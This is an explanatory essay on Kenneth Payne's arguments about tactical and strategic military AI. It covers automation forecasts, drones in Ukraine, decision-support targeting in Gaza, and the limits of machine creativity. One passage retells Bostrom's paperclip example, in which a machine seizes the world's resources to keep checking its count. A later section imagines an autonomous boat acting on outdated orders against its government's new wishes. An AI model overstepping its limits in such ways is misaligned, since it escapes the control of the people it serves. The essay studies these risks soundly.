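# Kenneth Payne on tactical AI, strategic AI and the limits of military automation

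## What does Payne mean by tactical and strategic AI?

Kenneth Payne is Professor of Strategy at King's College London and a political psychologist who studies how artificial intelligence affects war. He also advises the UK Parliament's Defence Committee on AI, according to *Professor Kenneth Payne*, his profile at RUSI, the British defence think tank where he is a fellow. In 2016 he and the AI researcher Kareem Ayoub published an article on AI and strategy in the Journal of Strategic Studies, and two books followed, *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) and *I, Warbot* (2021). He has since run experiments on large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer and reason in words. He tested them on game theory in 2025, and in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) he put them in charge of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis.

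For most of that decade he has argued that machines will take over much of the fighting in a war long before they can decide what the war is for. He usually describes this as a contrast between tactical and strategic AI, which depends partly on the decision and partly on the machine.

### Levels of war, and kinds of machine

Armed forces divide war into levels. At the tactical level, they fight individual engagements, such as one aircraft against another. At the operational level, commanders combine those engagements into a campaign in one theatre and make decisions such as when to commit reserves. At the strategic level, leaders decide what to use force for, how much to risk, and when to escalate or stop.

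In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, Payne considered where a machine might replace a person at each level of war. It might fly a fighter aircraft. It might also coordinate separate fights and commit reserves to outmatch the enemy, which he found "entirely plausible". Strategy involves judging what the other side intends, how hard it will fight to keep what it holds, and what we ourselves want. Payne expected people to keep a role in these judgements for the rest of his lifetime. That implies a level above which people, not machines, decide. He called this handover point a "firebreak" and placed it somewhere between the operational and strategic levels, but said its exact position was unclear.

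A narrow AI performs well in one kind of task but does not carry its skill over to others. In *Warbots*, her review of *I, Warbot*, the defence researcher Emma Salisbury (2021) points out that a program built for chess cannot play Go. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would reason flexibly across many kinds of task, as people do. The same system might play chess, plan a convoy's route and work out why an enemy had suddenly offered a truce.

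The label "tactical AI" refers both to the level of war at which a decision falls and to how general the intelligence making it is. Payne's early work mostly links the two. In his May 2016 blog post *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence*, he expected the military effect of AI to come from "tactical, domain specific" systems, and discussed machine strategy under the heading of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The two main AI chapters of *Strategy, Evolution, and War* are titled "Tactical artificial intelligence arrives" and "Artificial general intelligence does strategy".

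The pairing made sense at the time. Every AI system that worked in 2016 was narrow, and strategy seemed to demand just the flexibility that narrow systems lacked. But nothing ties the two questions together by definition, and once they come apart there are four cases to consider:

| | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical level** | A program that flies a fighter in a dogfight | An AGI flying the same fighter |
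| **Strategic level** | A data-analysing adviser to national leaders | An AGI that makes strategy |

Payne supplied an example for the bottom left. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the journal *Survival*, describes an AI "oracle" for leaders. It would work through vast datasets, test accepted wisdom, discard spurious associations and pet theories, and identify an enemy's weak points. Payne expected it to have considerable shortcomings in this role into the long term, but also to be free from groupthink, confirmation bias, over-optimism and office politics. He does not call the oracle narrow, but he notes that intelligence agencies were already using narrow systems to find patterns in large datasets. Today the oracle would be called a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information or proposes options while a person makes the decision.

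Salisbury opens her review with a much older Soviet case, VRYAN, a KGB computer model from 1979 that processed more than 40,000 metrics to give warning of an American nuclear strike. The model was very narrow, but its users applied it to an extremely strategic question.

Payne was less interested in the top right of the table. In the *Survival* article, he expected more general systems to bring a greater military advantage eventually, but thought narrow, specialised systems might outperform them in their own fields for a long time. There is little reason to wait for an AGI to fly an aircraft if a specialised system flies it better.

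Tactical AI can also have strategic effects, which makes it easy to confuse with strategic AI. Payne imagines shoals of underwater robots waiting at bottlenecks in the ocean, where they detect submarines by sensing tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field. Some of those submarines carry the missiles that a nuclear power would use to answer a first strike, so the robots could weaken a country's deterrent. They would still be tactical AI, because their job is to detect submarines and not to decide strategy.

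### Why strategy is psychological

Payne bases the distinction on the premise that "Strategy is psychology", a heading in the *Survival* article. He uses "strategy" to mean the purposeful use of organised violence for political ends, and he holds that people do this with minds that evolved to deal with other minds. The central faculty is theory of mind, the ability to reason about what another actor believes, wants and will do.

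He illustrated the point in an Oxford talk of about 2016, *Strategy Evolves from apes to Artificial Intelligence*, with an experiment on chimpanzees. Two animals sit back to back and each picks a shape. One wins a treat if the shapes match, the other if they differ. The chimpanzees came very close to the mathematically best way of playing, and adapted quickly when the payoffs changed. Humans did much worse. Payne thinks the chimpanzees respond to the rewards, while the humans try to guess what the opponent is thinking, which gets in the way in such a simple game. He does not conclude that chimpanzees are the better strategists. The result is relevant when a machine wins a board game, because playing a bounded game well is a different skill from reading an opponent, and trying to read the opponent can even make play worse.

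Where did the human habit come from? Payne's answer is war, and it leans on a piece of mathematics that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. If fighting is a melee, in which several people can gang up on one, a group's fighting power grows with the square of its numbers:

$$\text{fighting power} \propto N^2$$

If a group's fighting power grows with the square of its numbers, a band of 150 has nine times the power of a band of 50. In one-on-one duels, power grows only in proportion to numbers, so the larger band has three times the power. Early human warfare was mostly raid and ambush, so Payne argues that it heavily rewarded large groups. People in large groups had to cooperate with others who were not kin, and so had to work out whom to trust.

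Shaffer (2019), reviewing *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, calls the book "highly speculative" and adds that Payne is open about that. Payne's later argument probably does not need the evolutionary story, though. It needs only the observation that war leaders spend much of their effort guessing at intentions and resolve, and that they do so with human emotions and biases, which is far easier to accept. Payne has kept the premise throughout, and in 2026 he was still using the phrase "strategy is psychology", by then to describe what he thought language models had grasped.

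### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The premise explains why Payne thinks AI could change strategy more deeply than the atomic bomb did.

Bernard Brodie, an early American nuclear strategist, is supposed to have said on hearing of the bomb that everything he had written was obsolete. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, later made a more careful case for a nuclear revolution. Conventional defences work mainly by denial, stopping an attacker from getting what it wants, while nuclear weapons work by threatening punishment. Once both sides have arsenals that can survive a first strike, the side losing a limited war can still annihilate the winner. Neither side can know beforehand that a small war will stay small, so Jervis concluded that war between nuclear powers had become extremely unlikely.

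Payne grants much of this. Nuclear weapons reshaped armed forces, redistributed power and required new thinking about deterrence. But he doubts that they revolutionized strategy itself. States still practised denial by hardening and hiding their targets, and armies had threatened retaliation long before 1945. His more important objection is that the same kind of mind remained in charge. Leaders still had to judge credibility, read signals and guess how far the other side would go. In the 1950s and 1960s, some theorists used game theory to work out how a purely calculating player should handle nuclear force. But Payne argues that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, decision-makers were frightened and confused as well as deliberate and calculating, and their actions bore little relation to the models.

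Nuclear weapons changed what leaders could destroy, but humans still decided whether to use them. AI could bring a different kind of mind into that decision.

Payne gave the example that people tend to value what they hold above what they might gain, and gamble more when they are losing. In war this favours the defender, who is fighting to keep something. A machine might not share this bias, which would remove one of the psychological advantages of defence. Payne took this, together with the speed of AI, as a reason to expect that AI would favour attack. He did not assume that a less biased strategist would be safer. Leaders sometimes fight over wounded prestige, and a machine without pride might not respond to the same provocation. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the pride was a mistake or part of what the people wanted to defend.

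The *Survival* article also compares AI with nuclear weapons in other ways. Both technologies need rare expertise, and a few states lead in both. But AI research has no clear border between civilian and military work, and armed forces can use AI at every intensity of conflict, whereas a strong taboo sets nuclear weapons apart. Payne also expected a better algorithm to defeat a slightly worse one outright, while North Korea's crude nuclear arsenal can deter far more sophisticated opponents. These claims are about power and regulation, and they could all be true without AI being revolutionary in Payne's sense, which depends on the minds making the decisions.

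Payne's history of strategy slightly complicates the claim. He treats writing as an early form of artificial intelligence, because it let people move part of their thinking outside their heads. By that account, strategists have had help with their thinking for thousands of years. Shaffer reports Payne's reply that AI is a technology for making decisions as well as for processing information. That distinction fits an autonomous weapon or an AGI well, but it fits the oracle less well, because the oracle only advises a president. The article's closing sentence allows for this, since it says only that non-biological intelligence may "shape" human strategy, which advice can do. The psychological revolution would then be gradual and start well before any machine takes command.

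In his review of *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) for the US Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Aaron Cross interprets Payne as arguing that tactical AI still fits human strategic logic, while AGI would reach its conclusions in a way foreign to humans. But in the Carnegie Council interview three years after the book, Payne found something "a little bit revolutionary" even in the prospect of non-human minds making tactical decisions about killing.

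### "Never" or "not yet"?

Readers often turn the distinction into a rule. Salisbury concludes that armed forces should consider AI only where it can add value, "in tactics, not in strategy". Shah (2023) writes in *I, Warbot*, a review from Pakistan's National Defence University, that Payne concludes AI systems "will never be strategists". Anja Kaspersen, who interviewed Payne for the Carnegie Council, presented much the same reading to him as the main argument of his book.

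He told her that AI is brilliant at tactics but rather poor at strategy, "for now, at least". He had already taken this view in the 2016 blog post, which opens with the question of whether machines will be good strategists. His reply is yes, "but not yet, or any time soon". He saw no barrier in principle to machines becoming good strategists because he was a functionalist, someone who thinks that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot* (Hoffman, 2023) quotes a sentence from *I, Warbot* that is milder than the summaries: "Warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists." Hoffman, a researcher at the US National Defense University, presents it as a judgement about the present and the immediate future.

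Salisbury's advice was about the machines of 2021, and Payne was about as cautious on timing. He told the Carnegie Council that AGI was a very long way off. But he did not want AI kept out of strategy, even in the near term. Over the next decade or so, he expected it to take part in human-machine teams, in which a person and an AI system work on a decision together. His model was centaur chess, in which players try out their ideas on a computer before they move. Most military discussion of such teams concerned drones flying beside a pilot, but he thought the more interesting teams would include the people deciding whether to fight.

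## Where does Payne expect automation first, and how has the forecast fared?

Payne expected machines to take over intelligence work before they took over much of the fighting. He set out that order in November 2015 in a blog post, *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, and added to it over the next six years:

| Task | What Payne expected | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence data | Machines will search huge quantities of data in near real time | 2015 |
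| Tracking targets | Machines can already pick out targets in cluttered surroundings, and will learn the daily habits of people in cities | 2015 |
| Flying and driving | Progress will be slower, but machines will eventually outperform crewed vehicles. In 2018 aircraft could fly themselves but not carry out complex missions, and land robots were clumsy on rough ground | 2015, 2018 |
| Air combat | Machines will beat the best human pilots | 2015, 2018 |
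| Logistics | AI will transform supply, along with surveillance and weapons design | 2018 |
| Swarms | Networked machines will learn from one another and act in very rapid sequence, which will favour the attacker | 2018, 2021 |

Payne gave few dates for his predictions. In 2015 he wrote of "the next decades" and in 2018 of the "short to medium term", so the order in which he expected automation to arrive is easier to check than the timing.

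### Why these tasks suit machines

A dogfight has most of the features that make a task easy to automate. An aircraft has a limited set of controls and obeys known physics, and it is clear who won. Developers can run the fight in a simulator as often as they like and let the program learn from the results. Speed also matters a great deal. In 2016 Nicholas Ernest and colleagues described a program that outperformed an experienced military pilot in simulated combat, and Payne cited it in 2018. In *The British way in AI warfare* (Wavell Room, 2021) he cited another that had beaten a human pilot 5–0, again in simulation.

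Finding tanks in satellite pictures is easier to automate than strategy, because there are many pictures to learn from and someone can check the answer. Payne noted in 2018 that the data are more ambiguous at the strategic level, and that it is less clear what a machine should be trying to achieve.

War complicates even simple tasks, though. Salisbury recalls that early AI researchers had machines move blocks around in simplified "microworlds", and that the machines often performed poorly outside them. On a battlefield, the enemy is also trying to confuse the machine. Payne gave the example of a computer that confidently identified a picture of a turtle as a rifle.

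Shooting down incoming missiles is probably the task best suited to automation, and armed forces automated it long ago. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that countries have had automated air defences since at least the 1980s. A warship's crew can switch on an automatic mode when missiles may arrive too fast for people to respond. Accidents happened even in this narrow task, as when American Patriot air-defence systems hit their own side in 2003.

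### Speed against supervision

Speed is much of the attraction of these systems, but it also makes them hard to supervise. If a person must approve each shot, the machine has to send what it has found and wait for someone to review it and reply. In 2015 Payne pointed out that this exchange slows the machine down, can distort the message and gives the enemy a link to attack.

Payne thought it could be worthwhile for a robot to pause for guidance when facing a slow opponent, because losing a robot is better than killing the wrong people. But he called pausing "a poor strategy" against an enemy that has automated its own response. Each side may then hand over more control than it would like because it expects the other to do the same.

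By 2018 Payne was applying the same reasoning to the start of a war. A system that responds automatically to apparent threats could start fighting by mistake, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden swings in financial markets. Scharre fears something similar, which he calls a "flash war". Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, but Scharre sees no good way to pause a war. He expects fighting on that scale and at that speed to be decades away.

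In the 2021 Carnegie Council interview, Payne described a war game that the American research organisation RAND had run the year before, set in an East Asian crisis between the United States and its allies on one side and China on the other. People played both sides, apparently without computers, but they were told that each side had autonomous systems at the strategic level. As Payne remembered it, the players escalated quickly because they assumed that the enemy was more willing to leave escalation to its machines. Believing that those machines might move faster than a person was enough to cause this, although no machine had actually done so. This was only one game, and Payne wanted more experiments.

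In 2015 Payne opposed outlawing autonomous weapons, because adversaries were unlikely to cooperate and the technology was changing too fast to agree on definitions. In 2021 he used the F-35 fighter to show how hard the definitions would be. The pilot fires the missile, but chooses the target from information that the aircraft's software has already combined and filtered. A treaty against algorithms making life-and-death decisions would have to specify which part of that process it covered.

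Such a treaty would also be easy to break, because a remotely controlled system might be "one upload away" from an autonomous one, whereas a secret nuclear weapon needs a lot of infrastructure. If AI brings as large an advantage as Payne expects, states will be strongly tempted to cheat.

The F-35 example is a good argument against a ban on any AI influence over killing, but a less convincing one against a narrower rule, such as requiring a person to select every human target. Governments could probably define that rule, but they would struggle to verify compliance, because a drone could comply during an inspection and stop complying after a software update. Scharre also considers a total ban unrealistic, although he argues for more limited safeguards.

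### Submarines and the advantage of attack

Payne's example of submarine-hunting robots shows how a tactical system can unsettle the balance between nuclear powers. If the robots perform this one task well, a country that relies on hidden submarines can no longer count on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not Payne's, shows who has most to lose. Suppose a country has *n* submarines at sea and an enemy has a chance *p* of finding each one, independently of the others:

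$$P(\text{all found}) = p^n$$

If a country has four submarines at sea and an enemy has a 10% chance of finding each, the enemy finds all four one time in 10,000. If better sensors raise that chance to 90%, it finds all four about 66% of the time. For a country with a single submarine at sea, the risk rises from 10% to 90%. In practice the chances are linked, since a network that exposes one submarine would probably expose others on the same route, and this makes the enemy more likely to find them all.

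This fits Payne's view that AI makes a successful first strike more likely, above all against countries with small arsenals. He warned that countermeasures to nuclear weapons can themselves be dangerous, because a state that expects to lose its deterrent may be tempted to use it while it still can. But he claimed only that the robots could "complicate" hiding submarines, and an enemy that found the submarines would still have to destroy them all at nearly the same moment.

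Payne based his broader claim in 2018, that AI should favour the attacker, only partly on the psychology of defence. He also argued that the attacker chooses when and where to start, and that with mature AI this initiative alone might overwhelm the defence. In 2021 he put it more briefly: "Swarming favours the offence".

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test of these forecasts so far. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones accounted for 95% of battlefield strikes, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026), published in February 2026, describes machines increasingly holding the front line for Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia.

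Scharre said in October 2025 that people were remotely controlling most of the drones at the front, and that the drones were not really cooperating with each other. He thought cooperation would matter more than numbers, because 10,000 drones that each look for a target are very different from 10,000 that coordinate an attack. UnHerd, a British news and opinion site, similarly describes most of the combat as taking place through drone operators' video goggles.

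Jamming can cut the radio link between a pilot and a drone. One remedy is a drone that can find and hit its target alone. Another is a fibre-optic cable, which the drone trails behind it and which nobody can jam. By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). A computer on the ground could also steer a drone through the cable, so the figure does not prove that a person was flying every one. But cables let pilots keep control in places where jamming would otherwise have been a strong reason to use autonomous drones.

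*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) reports that cheap drones use AI to help spot and track enemy vehicles, and sometimes to guide themselves onto the target at the end of the flight. Most of the analysis happens at a ground station, because a small drone cannot carry enough battery power for heavy computing. The tracking that Payne expected has therefore arrived, but the swarms had not, at least by late 2025, when the typical drone was a piloted weapon with a few automated functions.

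That may change quickly. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that the war is speeding up the development of weapons that select and attack targets without human help.

The claim about attack has fared worse, at least on land. Scharre described the front lines as very static and thought drones were one of many reasons. Soldiers said they could not gather for an assault because drones overhead would see them and the defenders would prepare.

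Davis explains this with two models of combat. Under Lanchester's square law, which Payne used to explain why early humans fought in large groups, a force gains by concentrating. The law assumes continuous fire, as from rifles or artillery. Drones arrive in salvos, more like missiles at sea, and the naval researcher Wayne Hughes found that if a salvo there is larger than the defences can stop, even a weaker force can destroy a stronger one that has bunched together. Drones also make large salvos cheap. By Davis's figures, the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile buys more than 130 small attack drones, enough for 13 hits even if only one in ten succeeds. An army therefore has to stay spread out, gather briefly to take a position, and spread out again.

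Davis thinks it is wrong to frame the change as attack against defence, because defenders who gather in one place die too. That seems right, but attackers usually have to gather and move in the open, so the change hurts them more.

Away from the front, attackers have done better. According to Scharre, Ukraine used drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. The contest in the air is still changing. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia escalated its drone attacks during 2026 while Ukraine developed drones to intercept them.

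Payne could fairly reply that drones flown mostly by human pilots do not test a claim about mature AI, but autonomy would not hide a column of tanks from the drones above it. A swarm might attack without any troops behind it, but somebody would still have to take and hold the ground. Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, wrote the main rival account of what military AI is for. In *Robot Wars* (2024), he argues that writers on autonomous swarms underestimate how much the swarms depend on other weapons, and he rejects the idea that autonomous weapons will favour the attacker.

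### From single engagements to headquarters

Payne expected automation to extend beyond individual fights. In 2021 he described how tactical decisions gradually "pile up" into something more significant. A system that links many engagements and sends in the reserves already does much of an operational commander's job.

This helps to explain why he could not say exactly where the human handover point should be. There is no obvious break between these decisions, because each choice of target affects where the enemy is weak, which affects where the reserves should go, and eventually what a government can hope to gain from the war.

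So far, AI has reached the operational level mainly as an adviser. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, an American decision-support system whose progress Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) trace in *Beyond Targeting*. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in 2020, but the test did not go especially well. By 2022, 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had required 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 all American combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run operations, had licences. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

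Uptake has been slower elsewhere in the headquarters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose similar tools for keeping artillery supplied with ammunition and for planning air missions, which currently takes 72 hours, but as of July 2026 these tools did not exist. Payne had listed logistics as an early candidate for automation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find that the main obstacle is access to data. Much of it is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep for themselves, which can leave an army with little data that a machine can use.

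King (2025), in *AI, Automation, and War*, considers this kind of support the main military use of AI. He argues that AI will not replace commanders or combatants, and that armed forces will use it mostly to process information faster and on a larger scale than people can. Civilian technologists are moving into military headquarters as a result, and he expects their partnership with the armed forces to become a powerful "military-tech complex". According to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), King also rejects the idea of human-machine teams if it means that humans and machines have equal standing.

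Payne and King are closer than this suggests. Payne put data analysis first in 2015, and in 2021 he complained that drones got all the attention while much of AI's effect would be on background work such as data processing, recruitment and even booking annual medical checks. They disagree about what comes next. Payne thinks autonomy will follow, but in *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare* (Caithness Business, 2025), a reprinted article, King wrote that true autonomy was still rare in combat "and will remain so". He also stressed how many people the war in Ukraine still needed, including about 300,000 Ukrainians in frontline combat forces. The evidence up to late 2026 favours King's view that autonomy is rare, but it cannot settle whether autonomy will stay rare.

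King's argument is harder to reconcile with Gaza. Alnajar's short review for the Peace Research Institute Oslo cites figures from King's own book. An Israeli system called Gospel raised the number of targets from 50–100 a year to 100 a day. Another, Lavender, produced 428 a day, and officers had only 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male before authorising a strike. At that rate, one officer could approve a day's list in under two and a half hours.

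King replies that commanders' deference to AI is itself "a collective human choice". That is true of the decision to adopt the system, but Alnajar objects that choosing to defer is different from exercising meaningful oversight. These were formally decision-support systems with a person in charge, so a count of autonomous weapons would miss them. Payne looked for the handover point between humans and machines somewhere between two levels of war. In Gaza a person still approved each strike at the tactical level, but had only 20 seconds to do so, which left very little time to judge anything the machine had not already decided.

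## Why does he think creativity and judging intent are hard for machines?

Payne argued for keeping people in charge of strategy because he thought machines were poor at two things it requires. A strategist has to think of actions that nobody has already listed, and has to work out what people want, including the enemy and the strategist's own government. Payne made the case about creativity in May 2016, two months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go.

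### Creativity and AlphaGo

Payne argued in five steps:

1. Strategy is a creative process, because it is uncertain and the other side keeps reacting.
2. Creativity takes imagination, the ability to make unexpected connections and to sense meanings that are not obvious.
3. Random connections are not creative. An idea has to mean something in its context.
4. People typically need conscious thought to reflect on that meaning.
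5. AlphaGo did not reflect on what its moves meant, so it was calculating, not creating.

AlphaGo had learned by playing against itself many times, and used probabilities to narrow the huge number of possible moves to those most worth considering. Some of its choices looked radical to human players, who were tempted to credit it with intuition. Payne thought they were projecting a human thought process onto behaviour they could not explain.

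Payne also rejected the suggestion that AlphaGo might understand Go as people do. The philosopher John Searle had argued that something could produce good Chinese by following rules for handling symbols, without understanding a word. That argument might not apply to AlphaGo, whose neural network learned from experience which connections worked, roughly as a brain does, rather than manipulating symbols. But in Payne's view, things mean something to people only in conscious experience, which then feeds back into the workings of the brain.

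The argument depends heavily on step 4, its weakest step. Payne himself mentions Robert Louis Stevenson, who said his inner mind told him his stories while he slept. If so, Stevenson mostly chose and polished while awake, and AlphaGo could also choose between candidates. A commenter on the post raised blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage respond to objects they have no experience of seeing.

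Step 4 also fits awkwardly with Payne's functionalism. A functionalist can still think consciousness matters if it performs a function that nothing else can. But Payne would then need to show that a program like AlphaGo could not perform that function without consciousness, and he did not show this.

### Why war is harder than Go

Another claim in the same post has lasted better. Go has more possible sequences of moves than there are atoms in the universe, but the moves are all much alike, since players only place stones on a board. In his Oxford talk, Payne called the game a "toy universe" and contrasted it with the messy business of winning in Vietnam. A government in a border dispute can shell a bridge, bribe a general, recognise a breakaway province or ask a neighbour to mediate, and it may later think of other options.

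The rules of Go also settle who has won, so AlphaGo could practise without limit. Nobody can practise a war in this way. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, argues more broadly in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that AI has done well in commerce because peaceful economies supply plentiful data, many chances to train and the rule of law. War is rare and unpredictable, and it tends to undermine all of these conditions.

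None of this depends on whether a machine is conscious. Consciousness would not give it a list of moves or a way to practise, and a machine that found good plans without being conscious would be just as dangerous to its enemies.

As Salisbury reports it, Payne's argument in *I, Warbot* leaves out consciousness and draws on three kinds of creativity described by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Exploratory creativity discovers new things within existing rules, combinatorial creativity joins ideas in new ways, and transformational creativity goes beyond the original rules. By Salisbury's account, machines are excellent at exploration, only appear to combine ideas, and are incapable of transformational creativity. AlphaGo explored Go brilliantly, but it could not have decided to play a different game. Strategists do something like changing the game when they respond to an invasion with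 sanctions.

How much this matters depends on how open-ended war is. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, international relations scholars then at the University of Leicester, think Payne is inconsistent about this. In a note to their article, *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023), they point out that he calls some aspects of war "less bounded" but later treats war as unbounded. If boundedness is a matter of degree, better calculation could close the gap. Payne allowed for that in 2016, when he wrote that a general AI's creativity might be a "souped-up version" of AlphaGo's calculation, although he thought this would take a new approach. He had just seen the pessimists proved wrong about Go, a game that AI developers had expected to need another 20 years to master.

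AI can do far more by calculation in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. But nobody can check a strategy before a war the way software can check a proof. AI has done less well on more open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that models reused existing ideas in research tasks and relied on their first attempts.

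### Reading an opponent

Payne told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that judging what an enemy intends, and how hard it will fight, takes imagination and empathy. This follows from his premise that strategy is psychology. People can ask themselves what they would do in the enemy's place, because they know from their own experience what fear and wounded pride are like. A machine without those feelings has to infer intent from what the enemy says and does. The enemy will also be bluffing, and may not know how hard it will fight until the fighting starts.

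Machines could already read opponents in a limited way. In 2015 Payne noted that a program had learned to beat people consistently at poker by finding statistical patterns in how they played. He thought this relevant to war because Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, had compared it to a game of cards. The program did not need empathy, but it had a great many hands to learn from and each pot had an exact value, whereas a president facing a rival in a nuclear crisis may get only one chance.

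People are not especially good at judging intent either. Payne gives the examples of Nikita Khrushchev, who misjudged how the Americans would respond to missiles in Cuba, and the 1983 Able Archer scare, which he describes as inadvertent signalling. Empathy probably works best on people who resemble us, and enemies often do not. A machine should therefore be compared with a fallible human adviser, which makes its task easier than Payne's list of questions suggests.

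Payne's view was changing by November 2024. The summary of his audio essay, *Kenneth Payne asks* (Payne, 2024), describes AI as "capable of deducing human intentions". He later tested language models on this ability in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

### Serving one's own side

A machine also has to understand the people it works for. The British army practises mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. Since 2015, Payne has compared using autonomous weapons to an electronic form of mission command. Delegating in this way creates a principal-agent problem, because whoever receives a task may not do what the person who gave it wanted.

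Armies have always had this problem, but Payne said in 2021 that AI puts it "on steroids". A commander can imagine how a human subordinate will respond to a surprise, and can learn whom to trust. Both are much harder with a machine that thinks differently and acts faster. Human subordinates also compromise between conflicting aims and stop when the result is good enough, and Payne doubted that machines would.

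In the Oxford talk he borrowed an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone asks a very capable machine to make sure that there are 100 paperclips. It counts 100, but there is a tiny chance it miscounted, so it counts again, and eventually it seizes the world's resources to keep checking. The machine does this because its owner forgot to specify how certain it had to be, not because it is malicious.

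More careful instructions might solve the paperclip problem, but they would not fully solve the problem of revealed preferences, which are goals that people discover or change only as events unfold. Payne wrote in 2018 that people often do not know what they want, or how badly they want it, until the fighting has started. He asked whether a machine should act on what people wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it predicts they will want in future.

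Suppose a government sends armed autonomous boats to retake an island, with orders to sink any enemy transport nearby. On the third day the enemy secretly offers talks, and the government decides it would prefer a ceasefire to victory. Jamming has cut the link to the boats, and one of them finds a transport leaving the island with 800 soldiers aboard.

If the boat acts on what the government wanted at the outset, it sinks the ship, following its orders perfectly but probably ending the talks. If it acts on what the government wants now, it lets the ship go, but to do that it would have to guess that something had changed, perhaps from seeing the soldiers leave. Acting on what the government will want later is harder still. If the talks succeed, the government will be glad the ship escaped, but if they fail and the same soldiers return a month later, it may wish the boat had fired. The boat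 cannot simply predict which will happen, because whether the talks succeed depends partly on whether it fires.

The government could have told the boats to hold fire whenever they lost contact. But an enemy that learned of this rule could protect its ships by jamming the link.

A human captain might have done no better. In January 1815 British and American troops fought a battle at New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because news of the treaty had not arrived. The difficulty comes partly from war itself. Machines make it worse because they act faster and are harder to predict.

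Payne's answer in *I, Warbot* was a rule that a warbot should understand its user's intentions and "work creatively to achieve them". But even a tactical machine would then need creativity and the ability to judge intent, which he thought machines lacked. The boat has no part in making strategy, but it can ruin a strategy by misunderstanding its own side, so keeping AI at the tactical level would not avoid the problem.

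### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay divide the work between humans and machines differently. In *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), they argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which makes good data and human judgment more valuable. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), they compare this to how people want more butter when bread gets cheaper.

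By prediction they mean filling in missing information. By judgment they mean deciding what outcomes are worth. The standard formula for expected utility contains both:

$$\text{value of an action} = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) \times u(\text{outcome})$$

Prediction supplies *p*, the chance of each outcome if one takes the action, and judgment supplies *u*, how much one cares about that outcome. In the boat example, *p* includes the chance that the talks survive if the boat fires, and *u* includes how much the government values a ceasefire compared with the island.

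Goldfarb and Lindsay then sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Automation does well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

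The scheme leaves strategy to people, as Payne does, but it also separates his two problems with intent. Reading an opponent is largely prediction from poor data, so machines could improve at it. Deciding what one's own side wants takes judgment. A machine might guess a government's wishes very accurately, but the government could still change its mind, and would be entitled to. This seems a more durable reason for keeping people involved than any claim about what machines cannot do.

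The scheme also fits less neatly with the levels of war. In 2015 Payne expected fast tactical machines to take decisions away from senior commanders. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect difficult judgments to spread to junior personnel, who will have to decide whether a prediction is reliable and how to use it in a politically sensitive place. They also expect that when an AI is good at solving one problem, a clever enemy will change the problem.

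### Human-machine teams

Payne thought machines might still be useful to leaders, since his AI oracle might at least avoid groupthink and over-optimism. But he warned in 2021 that people pass their own unexamined assumptions on to a machine through its instructions and training data. An AI that has no motive to please the president could still reproduce the president's mistaken idea of the enemy.

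This is a reason to pair machines with people at the strategic level, as Payne proposed. Besides centaur chess, he mentioned a choreographer who takes suggestions from an algorithm trained on footage of dancers, and a musician who improvises with AI. In each case the machine offers something the person might not have thought of, and the person decides whether to use it. But leaders in a crisis can't discard a bad suggestion as harmlessly as an artist can, and they have no rules that define winning, as chess players do.

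An opponent also has to work out how the team makes decisions. In the RAND war game that Yuna Wong and colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), each side had a different mix of people and machines, and neither was certain about the other's. That uncertainty contributed to the rapid escalation Payne recalled. A government might therefore make a crisis safer by proving that people were in charge, although that would be hard to do.

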